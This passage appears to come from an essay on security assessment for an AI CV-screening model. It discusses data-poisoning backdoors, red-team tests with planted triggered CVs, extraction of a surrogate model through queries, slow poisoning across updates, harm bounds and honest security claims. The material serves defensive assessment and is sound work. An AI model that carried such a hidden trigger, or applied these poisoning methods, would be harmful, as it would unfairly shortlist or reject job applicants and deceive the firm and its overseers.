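**Training.** The firm keeps the base model's hash, the training code, the random seed and the exact list of records. A colleague who did not work on the system repeats the run and gets almost the same model. This is good evidence that the records describe what the firm did. It cannot show whether anyone altered the CVs or the code before the records began, or whether the base model already had a backdoor.

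Before release, the firm compresses the model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Batzolis and colleagues point out that a model can look harmless at full precision but behave differently after compression. The assessor therefore requires every test to use the compressed version.

**Testing.** The firm can't rely on published results for the backdoor defences it uses. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the same digits and small photographs that researchers use for certificates. It also tested 15 of the defences and found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones.

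The firm instead hires an outside team to plant 400 CVs in copies of its training data. The team tests two designs, with 30 training runs for each. It then adds the trigger to 2,000 CVs from unqualified applicants. The trigger does not raise their shortlisting rate by more than one percentage point in any run. With 95% confidence, either design would therefore raise the rate by more than that in fewer than 10% of training runs.

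The firm's data checks caught only 30 of the 400 planted CVs on average, so the attack failed mainly for reasons other than filtering. The test relies on the outside team being as skilled as a real attacker, and it doesn't cover false labels or triggers already in the base model.

To test resistance to extraction, a second team gets an ordinary client account and its own licence for the same base model. Before the team's first query, the licensed model agrees with the firm's system on 74% of 2,000 new applicants. After the team has submitted 20,000 CVs and tried three attacks, its best surrogate agrees on 82%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The assessors assume that a rival would do no better with the same number of queries. The test does not cover what a rival could do with more.

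### Deployment, updates and retirement

**Deployment.** A recruiter reviews every shortlist. To find out how much this helps, the assessor adds 60 unqualified applicants to real shortlists, and the recruiters reject 45 of them. About a quarter of wrongly shortlisted applicants would therefore get through, assuming the recruiters were no more careful than usual.

Recruiters never see the applicants the system rejects, so this review can't catch a backdoor that excludes qualified people. The firm starts sending a random 5% of rejections to a recruiter. If a backdoor wrongly rejected 40 people, the chance that a recruiter would see at least one of them is

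1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

But a single strange rejection looks like an ordinary mistake. The recruiter would probably need to see several before suspecting a pattern.

For extraction, the evidence is the firm's access settings and logs. The firm has verified each client's identity and capped each client at 20,000 CVs a year. Relying on this cap assumes that clients don't pool or sell their results, and the logs would not show it if they did.

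**Updates.** The firm retrains every quarter. If an agency sends 50 poisoned CVs each time, no single update looks unusual, but after two years the agency has planted 400. So the firm must count each source's CVs across the whole dataset, not just in the latest batch.

The firm must also decide how much testing to repeat. Ten training runs per design instead of 30 would be cheaper but weaken the bound from 10% to 26%. The firm decides to do ten runs per design each quarter and 30 once a year, and to report the 26% bound between the annual tests. All of this assumes that only the firm changes the system. If the maker hosts the base model and replaces it without notice, the firm's test results no longer describe the system in use.

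**Retirement.** When the firm replaces the system, it closes client accounts, deletes the model from each known location on a list, and gets written confirmation from its hosting company. The deletion step assumes the list is complete, and it does not affect any surrogate someone has already made.

The poisoned system's hidden preference may also pass to the next system if the firm trains it on the same CVs, or on shortlists the old system helped produce. Privacy rules may require the firm to delete old CVs, but it may still be able to keep a hash, a date and the agency's name for each one. If someone exposed the agency three years later, the firm could use these records to work out which models it had trained on that agency's CVs.

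### Two claims for each threat

The firm's marketing department would like to write: "Our system is resistant to data poisoning." This is too strong, since it names no attacker and no budget, and a buyer would naturally assume that it covers the base model. The evidence supports a longer statement:

> "We planted 400 CVs, as many as our largest agency has supplied, in copies of our fine-tuning data. We tested two designs, with 30 training runs for each. The trigger never raised the shortlisting rate of unqualified applicants by more than one percentage point. We did not test false decisions by recruiters, and we have not examined the base model's pretraining data."

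Another team could repeat this test and get a different result, so the claim can turn out to be wrong. The marketing version is so vague that the firm could dismiss almost any successful attack as something it never meant to cover.

On extraction, the department suggests: "Our usage limits prevent anyone from copying the model." The limits only slow down a client who keeps to them. The firm could instead write:

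> "An outside team with a client account and the same base model submitted 20,000 CVs. The team's best surrogate agreed with our system on 82% of new applicants, compared with 74% before the first query. We cap each verified client at 20,000 CVs a year. We have not tested several clients working together."

### When nobody knows the probability

Neither poisoning statement gives the probability that the system has a backdoor, and no one at the firm knows it. Risk assessors usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Without the probability, they can still assume a backdoor exists and ask how much harm it could do.

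*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) calls one way of limiting this harm *bounded deployment*. The operator restricts what the AI system may do, what it connects to and how far a failure can spread, and keeps a way to reverse its actions. The paper is about power grids and other critical infrastructure, but the approach also suits a screening system. The firm's model can read a CV and return a score, but it can't send emails, change applicant records or add anything to its own training data.

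Suppose an attacker submits a triggering CVs a day, the firm takes d days to notice and switch the system off, and recruiters catch a share c of the wrongly shortlisted applicants. The number who get through is at most

a · d · (1 − c).

With 20 triggering CVs a day, 30 days to notice, two days to switch off and recruiters who catch 75%, the number of applicants affected is 20 × 32 × 0.25 = 160. Noticing in 15 days would cut it to 85. Switching off a day faster would cut it by only five, so the firm should spend its money on detection.

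The weak point is d, because the firm might never notice the backdoor. The firm therefore sets a fixed limit that works even if the backdoor goes unnoticed. Once an agency has had ten applicants shortlisted in a month, a second recruiter must judge any others from that agency without seeing the score. The backdoor can then get at most ten of the agency's applicants a month shortlisted with only the ordinary review, unless the agency also operates under other names.

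The firm also needs something to use while the system is off. Last quarter's model works if the poison arrived this quarter, but if the backdoor is in the base model, every saved version has it. So the firm also keeps an older kind of screening program, which scores a CV by how many weighted keywords it shares with the job description. Punzi and colleagues note that such programs are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. The firm's program would do for a few weeks, and it shares no parameters with the base model.

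Finally, the firm writes down the events that reopen the assessment before its scheduled date:

- any change to the base model, including one the maker describes as minor;
- a source whose CVs in the training data exceed 400 in total;
- a new feature that shows clients more than they see now, such as a detailed score;
- a credible report that someone poisoned data the maker may have collected;
- a shortlisting rate for any agency that doubles within a quarter;
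- a published attack that works with a smaller budget than the firm tested;
- a rival's product that agrees with the firm's system on more than 85% of applicants.

The last event would not prove copying, but it would justify a closer look.

### Is acceptable residual risk enough?

Some security professionals would say that the firm has done what anyone can reasonably ask. Banks identify the likely attacks on their networks, take suitable measures, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep watching, but they don't prove that a break-in is impossible. The AI Act's risk management rules similarly require the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable, not to eliminate it.

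They can add that requiring a bound on the poison would do harm. Nobody can honestly give one for a large base model, so the rule would either ban most useful systems or encourage providers to make up a number. To meet the requirement, a firm might also spend its whole budget on certifying 50,000 CVs and nothing on the review that limits the damage. Ordinary measures also help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argued that signed files, isolation, data pipelines designed with poisoning in mind and drills would make the most severe outcomes less likely, though substantial harm would remain common as more organisations adopted AI.

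The opposing argument is that no one can call the residual risk acceptable without knowing roughly how large it is. A bank has decades of data on break-ins, and when it finds a flaw it can usually fix it and check that the fix worked. With poisoning, an assessor has few confirmed cases, an unknown detection rate and no reliable way to search for it. Risk registers still need an entry, though. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), for example, gives poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" profile. If a firm copies "low-frequency" into its register, it will be relying on a guess when it calls the risk acceptable.

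Those who want a bound also worry that readers will trust a claim that lacks one. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) studied platforms for sharing models and found that security-related wording in the documentation strongly shaped how safe users felt. A client who reads "resistant to data poisoning" will probably not ask how many CVs the testers planted, and a regulator can't use the phrase to compare two suppliers.

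The two sides partly answer different questions. The first question is whether the firm may use the system, and the second is what the firm may say about it. The demand for a bound is convincing on the second question. Meeting it takes little work, because the firm already knows its budget and only has to print it, along with the parts that have no budget.

Whether the firm may use the system is harder to decide, and here accepting residual risk is justified only where someone has limited the harm. Even if a backdoor existed, the firm could probably tolerate ten extra applicants a month from one agency reaching an interview. It has no such limit on wrongful rejections. The firm reviews only 5% of rejections, and a qualified applicant rejected because of a hidden rule would have no reason to suspect it. To call that risk acceptable, the firm would need either evidence that such a backdoor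 is unlikely, which it can't get, or enough recruiters to read the rejected CVs.
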